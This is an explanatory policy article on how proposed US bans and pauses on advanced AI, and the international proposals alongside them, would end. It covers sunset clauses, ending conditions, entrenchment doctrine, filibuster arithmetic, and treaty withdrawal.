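# Can a statutory ban on advanced AI be reversed, and does legal lock-in count for or against a pause?

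## Which bans on advanced AI have been proposed, and how would each one end?

A statutory ban on advanced AI is a law passed by a legislature that forbids companies and individuals from building or releasing AI systems above some level of capability or computing power. The United States has no such law, but members of Congress proposed two in 2026. The first, in March, was a moratorium on new AI data centers. The second, in September, was a ban on superintelligence combined with a pause on the most heavily trained systems. Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026, and one of the September bill's original backers now wants its measures at the top of the party's agenda.

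A law stays in force until something ends it, so it can outlast the majority or the reasons that produced it. This tendency is called legal lock-in. People who want to pause AI can see it as an advantage, since rivals and lobbyists would struggle to undo a ban, or as a danger, since a mistaken ban would be just as hard to undo. How much lock-in a ban would carry depends partly on the procedures of Congress and partly on the ban's wording, which differs between proposals more than their titles suggest.

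### Legal forms, and what ends them

In the United States, a bill becomes a statute when both houses of Congress pass it and the president signs it, or when Congress overrides a veto. An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch, and the same president or the next one can revoke it. Much of current federal AI policy is set by executive order. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of new models, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. If Congress passed a law requiring licences, the law would prevail over the order. A president cannot cancel a statute by order but can enforce it weakly.

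A federal agency issues rules under powers granted by statute. It usually has to publish a draft and take public comments before issuing a rule, and it follows much the same steps to withdraw one. A treaty binds the states that join it, and most treaties set out how a member may leave. A company can end a voluntary pause whenever it wants. Representative Greg Casar, the House sponsor of the September bill, dismissed commitments that firms base on their own risk tolerance, saying that "is not how this works in any other industry" (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

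A statute can end in four ways. Congress can repeal it, which takes a new law. It can expire under a sunset clause, which ends the law on a set date unless Congress renews it. It can reach an ending condition, an event that the law says will end the ban. Or a court can strike it down.

The ways a ban can end differ most in what happens if nobody acts. A ban with a sunset clause expires unless its supporters find the votes to keep it, while a ban with no end date stays in force until its opponents find the votes to remove it. Bans that end when a condition is met are harder to classify, because some conditions are events that will probably happen by themselves and others are events that somebody has to bring about. A condition can also leave open who decides whether the event has happened.

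Neither "moratorium" nor "pause" has a fixed length in law, though both words suggest something short. A moratorium without an end date lasts as long as any other statute.

### What the bans measure

Two ideas recur in the proposals. One is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while training a model. A common estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) that the model processes in training. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens comes out at 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 10^25 operations. Ten thousand chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would need about 29 days for that.

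A compute threshold is the number of training operations above which a rule covers a system. It appeals to lawmakers because a developer knows how many operations a training run will use before it starts, and an inspector can estimate the number afterwards from the chips used and how long they ran. But the number of operations is a loose measure of what a system can do. Better training methods extract more capability from the same number of operations, so a fixed threshold gradually lets through systems that lawmakers meant to cover. Cheaper chips have the opposite effect, because they lead developers to train ordinary commercial models with enough operations to exceed the threshold. Any ban that rests on a compute threshold and lasts for years therefore needs someone with the power to change the threshold.

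The other idea is superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains. Identifying it requires testing systems rather than counting chips, and judging which domains matter and how many of them make up "most".

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced this bill as S. 5493 on 23 September 2026. Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later. The bill combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause, and the two would end in different ways.

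The permanent part of the bill covers superintelligence. A system falls under the ban if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to Stan's (2026) report on the bill text, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the bill would prohibit developing, deploying, acquiring and distributing such systems. The sponsors present this ban as permanent, with no date or event that would end it. Landes writes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that once the category is in statute, reversing the ban would require Congress to act again.

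Neither test depends on whether the system is safe. A system that outperformed people in most fields would be illegal even if every specialist agreed that its developers had it under control, so no advance in safety research could lift the ban without a vote. Some of the bill's supporters make a more limited case. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, called a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future". Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Both are quoted in an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Someone could accept these arguments against building superintelligence now and still want a way to lift the ban later.

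When a ban has no ending clause, its definition matters more, because people who want more leeway will argue about what the ban covers. The sponsors of this ban have already changed its definition. In early September, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* proposed to cover systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, and systems that a developer could easily modify to reach that level. By the day of introduction, the sponsors' press release, as reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, referred only to AI that "exceeds" human performance across most domains. Under the later wording, a system that only equalled people would not meet the performance test. An administration that disliked the ban could narrow it further without a vote by reading "most domains"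 so strictly that no actual system qualified.

The bill would also ban some systems that fall short of superintelligence. Casar highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Roll Call reports include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. If that ban is separate from the pause, as Casar's description suggests, some systems would stay illegal after the pause ended. A developer might be able to make such a system legal by removing its dangerous capabilities, since the sponsors want the new department to supervise such removals. How much of the industry the ban affected would depend on how strictly the department interpreted "deceive".

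The temporary part of the bill is a pause that would start at once and apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 integer or floating-point operations. The head of the new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust that threshold every year. The Standard reports that during the pause, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune covered systems, or deploy those they had not yet released. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems.

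Accounts differ on what would end the pause. According to Stan, it ends when the new department "is fully staffed and has set clear rules". According to the sponsors' release, a federal body must be "up and running", with clear rules and processes for reviewing models. Roll Call mentions the department's establishment and its publication of safety rules. A department can be up and running within months of its creation, but hardly any federal department is ever fully staffed, since people leave and posts stay empty. If "fully staffed" were the legal test, a court could read it strictly and keep the pause in force for years, or it could accept the department secretary's word that staffing was sufficient.

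Neither the sponsors' release nor The Standard's account names an official who must certify that the condition has been met. In practice, the decision would depend on the president, who nominates the secretary; the Senate, which confirms the nominee; Congress, which funds the department; and the department, which writes the rules. Any of them could delay it. For example, Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but the Senate did not confirm a director until July 2013 because a large group of senators objected to the bureau's design. A pause that depended on a comparable confirmation would have lasted three years for reasons unrelated to the danger.

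Under this bill, withholding resources from the new department would prolong the pause, so a president who opposed AI regulation could end it sooner by filling the posts with sceptics and issuing minimal rules. A president who wanted a long pause could leave a few posts vacant. If the rules took too long, companies could go to court, since federal law allows judges to compel agency action that an agency has unreasonably delayed, but no judge can order the Senate to confirm a secretary. Unless the final text limits how far the yearly adjustment can move the threshold, a secretary could also raise it from 10^25 to 10^28, which would release most systems from the pause without ending it.

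Stan reports that after the pause, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Firms would submit plans before development and obtain final approval before public deployment. This licensing system has no reported end date either. If the department granted no charters, the effect could be much the same as continuing the pause.

The bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, but neither the start nor the end of the pause would depend on other countries. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause for this reason.

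### The AI Data Center Moratorium Act

Sanders had tried a different design six months earlier. On 25 March, he introduced S. 4214, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which restricts data centers rather than AI models. Developers need large data centers to train and run the largest models, so the bill's sponsors presented it as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI" in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, published by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

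The bill covers any site under common ownership that serves "the development or operation of artificial intelligence models at scale". It also covers any site that can draw more than 20 megawatts and either delivers at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or uses liquid cooling. From the day of enactment, construction and upgrading of these sites "may not commence or proceed", so half-built projects would stop too.

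The moratorium lasts until two things have happened. Congress must have enacted one or more laws that "ensure" a list of outcomes, and a provision in those laws must expressly terminate the moratorium. The list is long:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, to make sure that they are safe and effective and do not threaten workers' well-being, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
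- The economic gains of AI and robotics benefit workers, with policies to prevent job displacement and to share the wealth of the technology companies with the public.
- New or upgraded data centers do not raise consumers' utility bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment. They receive no government subsidy and create union jobs, and the communities they affect can reject them.

This ending condition has less legal effect than its demanding terms suggest. Only an act of Congress can contain a provision that expressly terminates the moratorium, so the moratorium ends when Congress passes a law to end it, which is how Congress can end any statute. The list of aims does not bind a later Congress, which could repeal the moratorium with a one-sentence act that achieved none of them.

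The list still gives defenders of the moratorium an agreed set of demands to hold out for, which may matter a good deal in a negotiation. Together with the requirement of an express termination, it also prevents the moratorium from ending by accident. Without that requirement, a developer could have argued in court that several later laws together already ensured everything on the list. Instead, the moratorium would remain in force even if Congress met every demand but forgot to expressly end it.

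The bill has no end date and names no official to decide whether later laws have achieved the listed aims. The secretary of energy must send Congress quarterly reports on each AI data center's finances, water and energy use, emissions, noise, wages and jobs, with a certification that the center has used no public subsidies. These reports would help members of Congress judge whether some of the aims for data centers had been met, such as those on climate, labor standards and subsidies. The reports need not cover whether AI products have become safer, so they would be of little help in judging whether the danger to "the future of humanity" had receded.

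Another section of the bill directs the secretary of commerce to prohibit exports of computing hardware for AI data centers, or for training and deploying AI at scale, to any country without laws comparable to those on the list. Under its own terms, this export ban would end one country at a time, as each legislature passed such laws. The termination provision that the bill describes applies only to "the moratorium under this subsection", so an act that used only those words would let data center construction resume in the United States but leave the export ban in place.

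Under the March bill, only Congress can end the moratorium. This risks late lifting, where a ban stays in place after the danger has gone or become acceptable. Under the September bill, Congress also decides whether to end the ban on superintelligence, but the pause ends when a department publishes rules. This risks early lifting, where a ban ends while the danger remains, because publishing rules doesn't show that the danger has passed.

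### The Statement on Superintelligence

The findings of S. 4214 quote two open letters that differ on how a ban would end. The March 2023 letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. It set no maximum length. The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, whose signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asks for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The ban should be "not lifted before there is broad scientific consensus" that developers can build such systems safely and keep them under control, and it should also stay until there is "strong public buy-in".

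Of these texts, only this one ties the end of a ban directly to the danger that justifies it. The permanent part of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has no such link. S. 4214 quotes the Statement in its findings, which have no binding force, but its binding clause lists different conditions.

The Statement is an open letter and lacks the detail a statute would need. It doesn't specify who would measure the scientific consensus or how broad it must be. Scientists might agree that a particular design was safe and disagree about the next one. Public buy-in could be measured by an opinion poll, a referendum or an ordinary vote in Congress, and these could easily produce different results in the same year. Under the words "not lifted before", consensus and public buy-in would allow the ban to be lifted, but somebody would still have to lift it. If Congress copied the sentence into law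 unchanged, a court would probably be the first body to decide what it meant.

Conditions can also apply to the start of a pause. According to the same findings, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in 2026 he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were also pausing, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would be "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. Such a pause would presumably also end when someone else broke it. Neither bill would release the United States in that case.

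### Proposals for an international halt

Two longer documents set out plans for an international halt. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, published a draft international agreement in November 2025. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill, and would track AI chips to check compliance. The halt would last until AI development can proceed without the catastrophic risks that motivate the halt. The ending condition is therefore a judgement about safety, as in the Statement, and governments would make that judgement.

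*A Narrow Path*, a plan published in October 2024 by people connected with the British campaign group ControlAI, begins with laws and institutions meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Later phases would set up an international system and then develop AI that people can control. The 20 years are the time the plan aims to gain, so they resemble a planning horizon more than a sunset clause. A government that adopted the plan would still have to decide whether its law expired in year 20 or simply came up for discussion.

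A member state can withdraw from an international agreement, a way out that a domestic statute lacks. Giving the agreement unlimited duration does little to prevent this. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union had no end date, but a party could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, and the treaty ended the following June without a vote in Congress. Lawyers still dispute whether a president may withdraw from a treaty without Congress, but presidents have done it. A statute passed to carry out an AI treaty would normally remain in force after the United States left the treaty, until Congress repealed it. American companies could then be under a ban that no longer applied to anyone else.

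The table compares the proposals. For the September bill it follows the sponsors' and press accounts above.

| Proposal | What it bans | What ends it | Who decides | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, permanent ban | Developing or deploying superintelligence | Repeal, or a court ruling against it | Congress and the president, or the courts | The ban continues |
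| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, pause | Training, modifying or newly deploying systems at or above 10^25 operations | A staffed department with safety rules in place | The department in practice, with the president and Congress controlling its staff and money | The pause continues; once it ends, charters apply |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act, moratorium | Building or upgrading AI data centers | New laws that meet a list of aims and expressly end the moratorium | Congress and the president | The moratorium continues |
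| AI Data Center Moratorium Act, export controls | Exporting computing hardware for large-scale AI use | Comparable laws in the receiving country | Foreign legislatures, with the secretary of commerce applying the test | The controls continue |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Developing superintelligence | At the earliest, broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in | Nobody named | The prohibition continues |
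| MIRI draft agreement | Training above 10^24 operations, and research toward superintelligence | AI development that can proceed without catastrophic risk | The member states | The halt continues, though members may leave |
| *A Narrow Path* | Building superintelligence | A target period of 20 years | Each government that adopts the plan | Depends on the law that each government passes |

None of the American proposals contains a reported sunset clause. In every row that describes a bill, inaction favours the ban.

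### Where the bills stand after the midterm elections

None of the bills has moved beyond committee. S. 5493 and S. 4214 went to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and H.R. 10538 went to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. When Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, the Associated Press said it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, which had failed to agree even on milder AI rules.

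After the election, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, one of the original lawmakers behind the House bill, called on X for a pause, regulation of the industry and a ban on superintelligence. She wanted them at the top of the Democratic agenda "on day 1". Landes objects that these are three separate requests. This matters for reversibility because a member could vote for the pause, which has an ending condition, and against the permanent ban, which has none.

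The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and every bill it has not enacted lapses then. The sponsors can reintroduce the same text under new numbers or rewrite the clauses on how each ban would end, as they have already rewritten the definition of superintelligence.

A Democratic majority also might not pass this bill. Its sponsors come from the party's progressive wing. Representative Ro Khanna, also a Democrat, responded to the September announcement by asking for an agreement with China on inspections and safety standards. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but said that "a more measured approach is necessary". ExecutiveGov reports that a bipartisan group of ten House members had meanwhile asked their leaders to speed up pending AI oversight bills.

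Voters gave clearer support to limits on data centers. According to a count Landes cites, about 33 of roughly 45 local ballot measures on data centers were restrictive and passed. The voters' main concerns were electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. This helps a proposal like S. 4214 more than one like S. 5493, and it suggests that a data center moratorium could depend on a coalition whose members would set different conditions for lifting it.

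President Trump remains in office until January 2029 and can veto any of these bills. He told the United Nations General Assembly in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever wins superintelligence wins. A ban could become law before 2029 only if he changed his mind or two-thirds of each chamber voted to override his veto.

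## What does it take to repeal a ban once it is law?

If Congress enacted one of these bans, a later Congress could end it with an ordinary law, even if the text described the ban as permanent. The hard part would be finding the votes. Repeal needs a majority of the House, 60 senators in most cases, and either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote of both chambers to override a veto. People or bodies that must consent before a law can change are called veto points. Britain has fewer of them than the United States, and the European Union has different ones, so the same ban could be easy to repeal in one place and very hard in another. A ban can also lose most of its effect without repeal, for example when a president declines to enforce it.

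### Why Congress cannot make a ban permanent

American courts have long held that one legislature cannot bind the next. The Supreme Court restated the rule in *Dorsey v. United States* (2012), saying that a later Congress is free to repeal an earlier statute, exempt a new law from it, or modify it. Justice Antonin Scalia dissented from the ruling but agreed on this point, which he traced to an 1810 case.

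A legislature can repeal a law even if the law calls itself permanent. *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (Levinson and Sachs, 2015) describes an Ohio statute that had "permanently established" a county seat. The Supreme Court held in 1879 that the legislature could move the seat anyway, because every legislature has the same power to repeal laws as its predecessors had to enact them. The permanent ban on superintelligence in the Sanders and Casar bill would therefore have no end date, but a later Congress could still repeal it.

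The rule also weakens conditions that a statute sets for its own repeal. *Dorsey* concerned an 1871 law under which repealing a penalty does not spare people who have already committed the crime, unless the repealing act "shall so expressly provide". In 2010 Congress reduced the mandatory minimum sentences for crack cocaine, but did not expressly extend the lower minimums to people who had already offended and were still awaiting sentence. The Court applied the lower minimums to them, reasoning that Congress can show its intention by implication and that an earlier Congress cannot make a later one use particular words.

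A later law could also override the clause in the March data center bill that calls for an express termination. Under *Dorsey*, an act that ordered ten large AI data centers to be built would probably override the moratorium for those sites without mentioning it. The clause would still apply where a later law did not contradict the moratorium.

Under the 1871 law, if Congress repealed an AI ban that carried criminal penalties and did not address past violations, a developer who had trained an illegal system the year before could still face prosecution.

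### Should a legislature be able to bind its successors?

A legislature entrenches a law when it protects the law from repeal by later legislatures. In *Legislative Entrenchment*, Posner and Vermeule (2002) argued that the rule against entrenchment has no good basis and that legislatures should be free to entrench laws within the constitution's other limits.

Posner and Vermeule use the example of a law that bans bicycles in the park and requires a two-thirds majority in both houses to repeal the ban. They argue that the law can stop a simple majority from repealing the two-thirds clause first and then the ban, by requiring two-thirds to repeal either one.

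Their most interesting argument compares entrenchment with sunset clauses, which nearly everyone accepts. Under a sunset clause, a later legislature must act to keep a law, while under an entrenching clause it can't end the law by an ordinary vote. In both cases, an earlier legislature has decided what its successors must do to get their way. They also argue that early legislatures shape what later ones can do anyway, because policies persist through inertia. Entrenchment can be useful too, since a government might borrow more cheaply if lenders knew that only a supermajority could repudiate the debt.

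Entrenched laws differ from laws with sunset clauses in practice, because a simple majority can re-enact a law that has expired but cannot repeal one that is entrenched. Posner and Vermeule would reply that this objection assumes the point in dispute, that a later majority has a right to get its way by passing a law. That may be a fair reply as constitutional theory, but when a ban covers a technology that legislators understand poorly, it matters a good deal whether a majority can correct a mistake.

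*Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation* (Roberts and Chemerinsky, 2003) and *Symmetric Entrenchment* (Rappaport and McGinnis, 2003) both reply to the article. Rappaport and McGinnis argue that the original meaning of the Constitution forbids entrenchment, which would in effect let Congress pass constitutional amendments by majority vote. But they do not think all entrenchment is undesirable, and would generally accept it where a law needs the same supermajority to pass as to repeal. Requiring a supermajority for passage should produce better laws, which would make up for the added danger of making them hard to repeal.

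By that standard, a ban that passed 51 to 49 but required 67 votes to repeal would be a bad law. A ban that needed 60 votes both to pass and to repeal would be much better, and the Senate's ordinary procedure already comes close to requiring that.

*The Law and Economics of Entrenchment* (Gilbert 2019) describes a tension in entrenchment, which makes law predictable and lets people rely on it but also frustrates democratic majorities. Levinson and Sachs report a consensus among constitutional theorists that Congress could ignore an entrenching clause. A supermajority requirement for repealing an AI ban would therefore probably have no legal force.

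Levinson and Sachs point out that politicians can also make a policy hard to repeal by political means, which they call functional entrenchment. No legal barrier protects Social Security, the American public pension system, but President Franklin Roosevelt designed it so that its beneficiaries would defend it. In their hypothetical example, a coalition that wants its climate rules to last could create tradeable emissions permits, whose owners would have a reason to defend the system, or drive polluting industries abroad, where they would have less influence on American politics. An AI ban could have similar effects. Firms that had paid to meet the new rules might not want competitors to escape them, and developers that had moved overseas would have fewer American employees to complain to Congress.

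### How a repeal bill gets through Congress

A repeal bill follows the same route as the ban it would undo. A member introduces it and the chamber's leaders send it to a committee, whose chair can decline to hold a hearing or a vote. Most bills get no further. In the House, 218 of the 435 members can force a bill out of committee by signing a discharge petition, but majority-party members seldom defy their leaders this way. If the bill reaches the floor, a simple majority passes it.

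The Senate is harder because of the filibuster, which lets a minority block most bills by refusing to end debate. Ending debate still takes 60 votes, so 41 senators can stop a repeal that the other 59 want. Democrats will hold 56 seats from January 2027 (Shutt and Figueroa, *Schumer Defeats Van Hollen In Closed-Door Vote For US Senate Majority Leader*). Senator Chuck Schumer, whom Senate Democrats re-elected as their leader on 1 December, has refused to commit on the filibuster since the election (Mesa, *Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle*, 2026). His defeated challenger, Chris Van Hollen, wanted to abolish it. Schumer has said that Democrats will "discuss, at great length" whether to change or end it (Jewish Insider, *Schumer handily defeats Van Hollen in Senate majority leader race*, 2026).

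If the president vetoes the repeal, overriding the veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes.

Budget reconciliation bills, which deal with taxes and spending, are an important exception to the 60-vote rule because they need only a simple majority in the Senate. A plain repeal of an AI ban would probably not qualify, because the Senate excludes provisions whose effect on the budget is incidental to their purpose. But drafters can sometimes meet this test by tying a policy to money. In 2025 Republicans put a moratorium on state AI regulation into a reconciliation bill by linking it to broadband grants. The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on these rules, allowed a version of it, but the Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Opponents of a federal ban could try something similar, perhaps by cutting money for its enforcement.

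The 60-vote rule is also easier to change than the rest of the process. It does not appear in the Constitution, and 51 senators can override it by setting a new precedent. Democrats did this for most presidential nominees in 2013, and Republicans did it for Supreme Court nominees in 2017. Some scholars regard the Senate's rules on ending debate as a forbidden form of entrenchment. *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part I)* (2013), a post on the congressional law blog Point of Order, disputes that this view is an overwhelming consensus and names several legal experts who reject the view.

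The filibuster has survived mainly because senators expect to need it. KIOS's *Under pressure from President Trump, can the filibuster survive 2026?* (2026) explains that members of a majority know they may soon be in the minority. Supporters of an AI ban face the same risk. If Democrats abolished the filibuster to pass a ban, a later Republican majority could repeal the ban with 51 votes. And if a ban passed with 60 votes and the Senate later abolished the filibuster, the ban would need fewer votes to repeal than it had needed to pass.

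### Counting the votes

The political scientist Keith Krehbiel explained in *Pivotal Politics* (1998) why laws can survive even when most legislators want to change them. Suppose we rank the 100 senators from number 1, who likes the AI ban most, to number 100, who likes it least. Repeal needs 60 votes, and the easiest to win are those of senators 41 to 100. Senator 41 is therefore the pivot, the senator whose vote decides the outcome. If the president vetoes the repeal, its supporters need 67 votes and the pivot becomes senator 34.

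Passing a ban takes 60 senators if the president is willing to sign it and 67 if he is not. Suppose that 45 senators and the president support a ban. They are 15 votes short of passing one, but if a ban is already law, its 55 opponents are 12 votes short of overriding the president's veto of a repeal. Either way, the law stays as it is. The same is true for any level of support from 34 to 59 senators if the president supports the ban, and from 41 to 66 if he opposes it. Krehbiel calls this range the gridlock interval, and its width is a measure of legal lock-in.

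The model also suggests that opponents could often loosen a ban before they could repeal it. For example, on a scale from 0 (no restrictions) to 100 (a total ban), a pivotal senator whose ideal is 60 would vote against repealing a total ban, because the ban is 40 points from that ideal and full repeal is 60. But the senator would prefer any law between 20 and 100 to the ban, so a proposal at 25 would pass even though it removes most of the restrictions.

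A worked example shows how much opinion would have to move. Say that a ban passes the Senate by 62 votes to 38. The number of supporters who must change sides, or lose their seats to opponents of the ban, is

switches = votes needed for repeal − votes already against the ban

If 38 US senators opposed the ban, 22 of its supporters have to switch to reach the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster, assuming the president will sign the repeal. If he vetoes it, the Senate needs 67 votes to override him, so 29 have to switch. In a chamber of 650 members that decides everything by simple majority, roughly like the British House of Commons, a ban passed by 350 votes to 300 can be repealed with 326 votes, so 26 members have to switch.

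| Situation | Votes needed for repeal | Already against the ban | Supporters who must switch or be replaced | Share of original supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Senate, president signs | 60 | 38 | 22 | 35% |
| US Senate, president vetoes | 67 | 38 | 29 | 47% |
| US Senate without the filibuster, president signs | 51 | 38 | 13 | 21% |
| 650-seat chamber, simple majority | 326 | 300 | 26 | 7% |

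Repeal would require more than a third of the 62 senators to switch, but only a small fraction of the 350 members, even though the absolute numbers, 22 and 26, are similar. Part of the gap comes from the larger majority in the Senate example, where the ban's supporters would have needed 60 votes to pass it. Abolishing the filibuster would reduce the number of switches from 22 to 13 if the president was willing to sign the repeal. It would make no difference if he vetoed it, because an override takes 67 votes either way.

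Elections alone would take time to change 22 votes. About a third of the Senate faces the voters every two years, so roughly 21 of the ban's 62 supporters would be up for election each time. If every one of them lost to an opponent of the ban, repeal would have 59 votes, one short. By comparison, Democrats flipped nine Republican-held seats in November 2026, which Mesa describes as their strongest midterm performance in decades. Quick repeal would therefore require many senators to change their minds while in office, which does happen when a policy fails visibly or a danger turns out smaller than feared.

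A ban passed over a veto would be harder to repeal. If Congress enacted one against President Trump's wishes before 2029, at least 67 senators would have supported it. Even with Trump ready to sign a repeal, at least 27 of them would have to change sides for it to reach the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster.

These counts leave out the House and assume that senators vote on the ban alone, but senators also trade votes across issues and worry about their own party. The New Republic's *Why I’m Nervous as Hell That the Democrats Are Going to Screw*, an opinion article about the new Congress, argues that three Republicans might vote with Democrats to end a filibuster but that a fourth, who would supply the sixtieth vote, could expect a well-financed primary challenge. For the same reason, the last few of the 22 switches could be the hardest to get. However, the leaders of a determined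 majority can offer a lot to a senator whose vote decides the outcome.

### Repeal in other systems

George Tsebelis, another political scientist, generalised this kind of analysis in *Veto Players* (2002). He defines a veto player as a person or group whose agreement is needed to change the law. Policy becomes harder to change as the number of veto players grows and as their preferences move further apart, but a veto player who always agrees with another adds no obstacle. The outcome also depends on who makes the proposal, because the proposer can choose the option it likes best among those the others would accept.

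**The United Kingdom.** A British government with a disciplined majority in the House of Commons is close to being the only veto player. The House of Lords can delay most bills for about a year, and royal assent is a formality. According to UK Parliament's *Parliament's authority*, no Parliament can pass laws that future Parliaments cannot change. For example, a 2011 act required the votes of two-thirds of MPs for an early election. When the government failed to get them in October 2019, Parliament passed a separate act setting an election date, which needed only a simple majority.

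The Political Quarterly notes that scholars still argue about whether Parliament could legally limit its successors. Posner and Vermeule point to the laws that united England with Scotland and Britain with Ireland, which their drafters meant to last forever. Parliaments departed from these laws in the nineteenth century, but by then the laws had outlasted many constitutions. Even where repeal is legally simple, a law can last a long time if nobody with a majority wants to reopen it.

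**The European Union.** In most fields, only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose a law or its repeal. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, can ask for a proposal, but the Commission may refuse if it gives reasons. An EU ban on advanced AI could therefore survive even if majorities in both bodies wanted to end it. Once the Commission has made a proposal, repeal normally needs a majority in Parliament and the votes of at least 15 of the 27 governments, together representing at least 65% of the EU's population. If the Commission proposes only a small change and objects to full repeal, the governments generally have to be unanimous to overrule it. A single country could not repeal the ban for itself, because EU law prevails over national law.

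**Constitutional bans.** In testimony to Congress quoted by Levinson and Sachs, the constitutional scholar Laurence Tribe said that "only by a constitutional amendment can one truly bind the future". Amending the US Constitution normally takes two-thirds of both chambers of Congress and the approval of three-quarters of the states, so 13 states could block the repeal of a constitutional ban on AI. Americans have repealed only one amendment, the ban on alcohol, which lasted from 1920 to 1933. But 38 states would first have to approve an AI amendment, and no current proposal calls for one.

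How hard it is to repeal a ban passed by popular vote depends on local law. In California, the legislature cannot repeal a statute that voters adopted by initiative unless the voters agree or the initiative allows it. Swiss voters can write a ban into the constitution, and removing it then takes another national vote, with a majority of both voters and cantons. British referendums bind Parliament only if Parliament has legislated for that. The United States has no national referendum, so these rules matter most there for state and local measures, such as the restrictions on data centers that voters passed in November 2026. Some city councils could reverse such a measure themselves, while others would have to ask the voters again.

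A state can leave a treaty on the treaty's own terms, or at any time if all the other parties consent. If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties generally doesn't let a state withdraw unless the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it. A state that leaves on that basis must give 12 months' notice. Another party's serious breach can also justify suspending or ending a treaty.

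Arms control treaties usually contain a withdrawal clause with a short notice period. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has much the same "supreme interests" clause as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty but requires only three months' notice, and each member judges for itself whether the clause applies. The treaty banning anti-personnel mines requires six months' notice, and a country at war when that period ends cannot leave until the war is over. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states all gave notice that they were withdrawing from the mine treaty, citing the threat from Russia. An AI treaty with similar terms would be weakest when its members most feared each other.

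A treaty, unlike a statute, can be easier for the United States to undo than to adopt. Joining requires a two-thirds vote of the Senate, but presidents have left treaties without any vote. Congress can also override a treaty within American law by passing a later statute that contradicts it, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 1889, though the country would still be in breach of its obligations to the other parties.

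### Ways to end or weaken a ban without repealing it

Posner and Vermeule list ways a legislature could get around its own ban on bicycles in the park. It could declare that two-wheelers made after 1900 are "shmicycles", which the ban does not cover. It could order the police to concentrate on litter, or give a tax cut to anyone fined for cycling. It could close the park and reopen it as a recreational area. Governments have used serious versions of most of these methods.

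Congress will often amend a ban that it would not repeal. An amendment needs the same votes as a repeal, but its sponsors can attach it to a large bill that members feel they have to pass, and a narrow change to a definition attracts little attention. The 2018 farm bill removed hemp with a very low concentration of THC, the main intoxicant in cannabis, from the legal definition of marijuana, and companies were soon selling intoxicating products made from legal hemp. Congress similarly legalised weak beer in 1933, months before the states ratified the repeal of Prohibition. Changing a few words in the definition of superintelligence, or exempting systems that a company uses only internally, could weaken an AI ban in the same way.

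An agency can also redefine what a ban covers, for example by raising a compute threshold. This has carried more legal risk since the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright* (2024) that judges should no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. The ruling matters less where Congress has expressly authorized the agency to set a number, as the September bill does with its annual adjustment.

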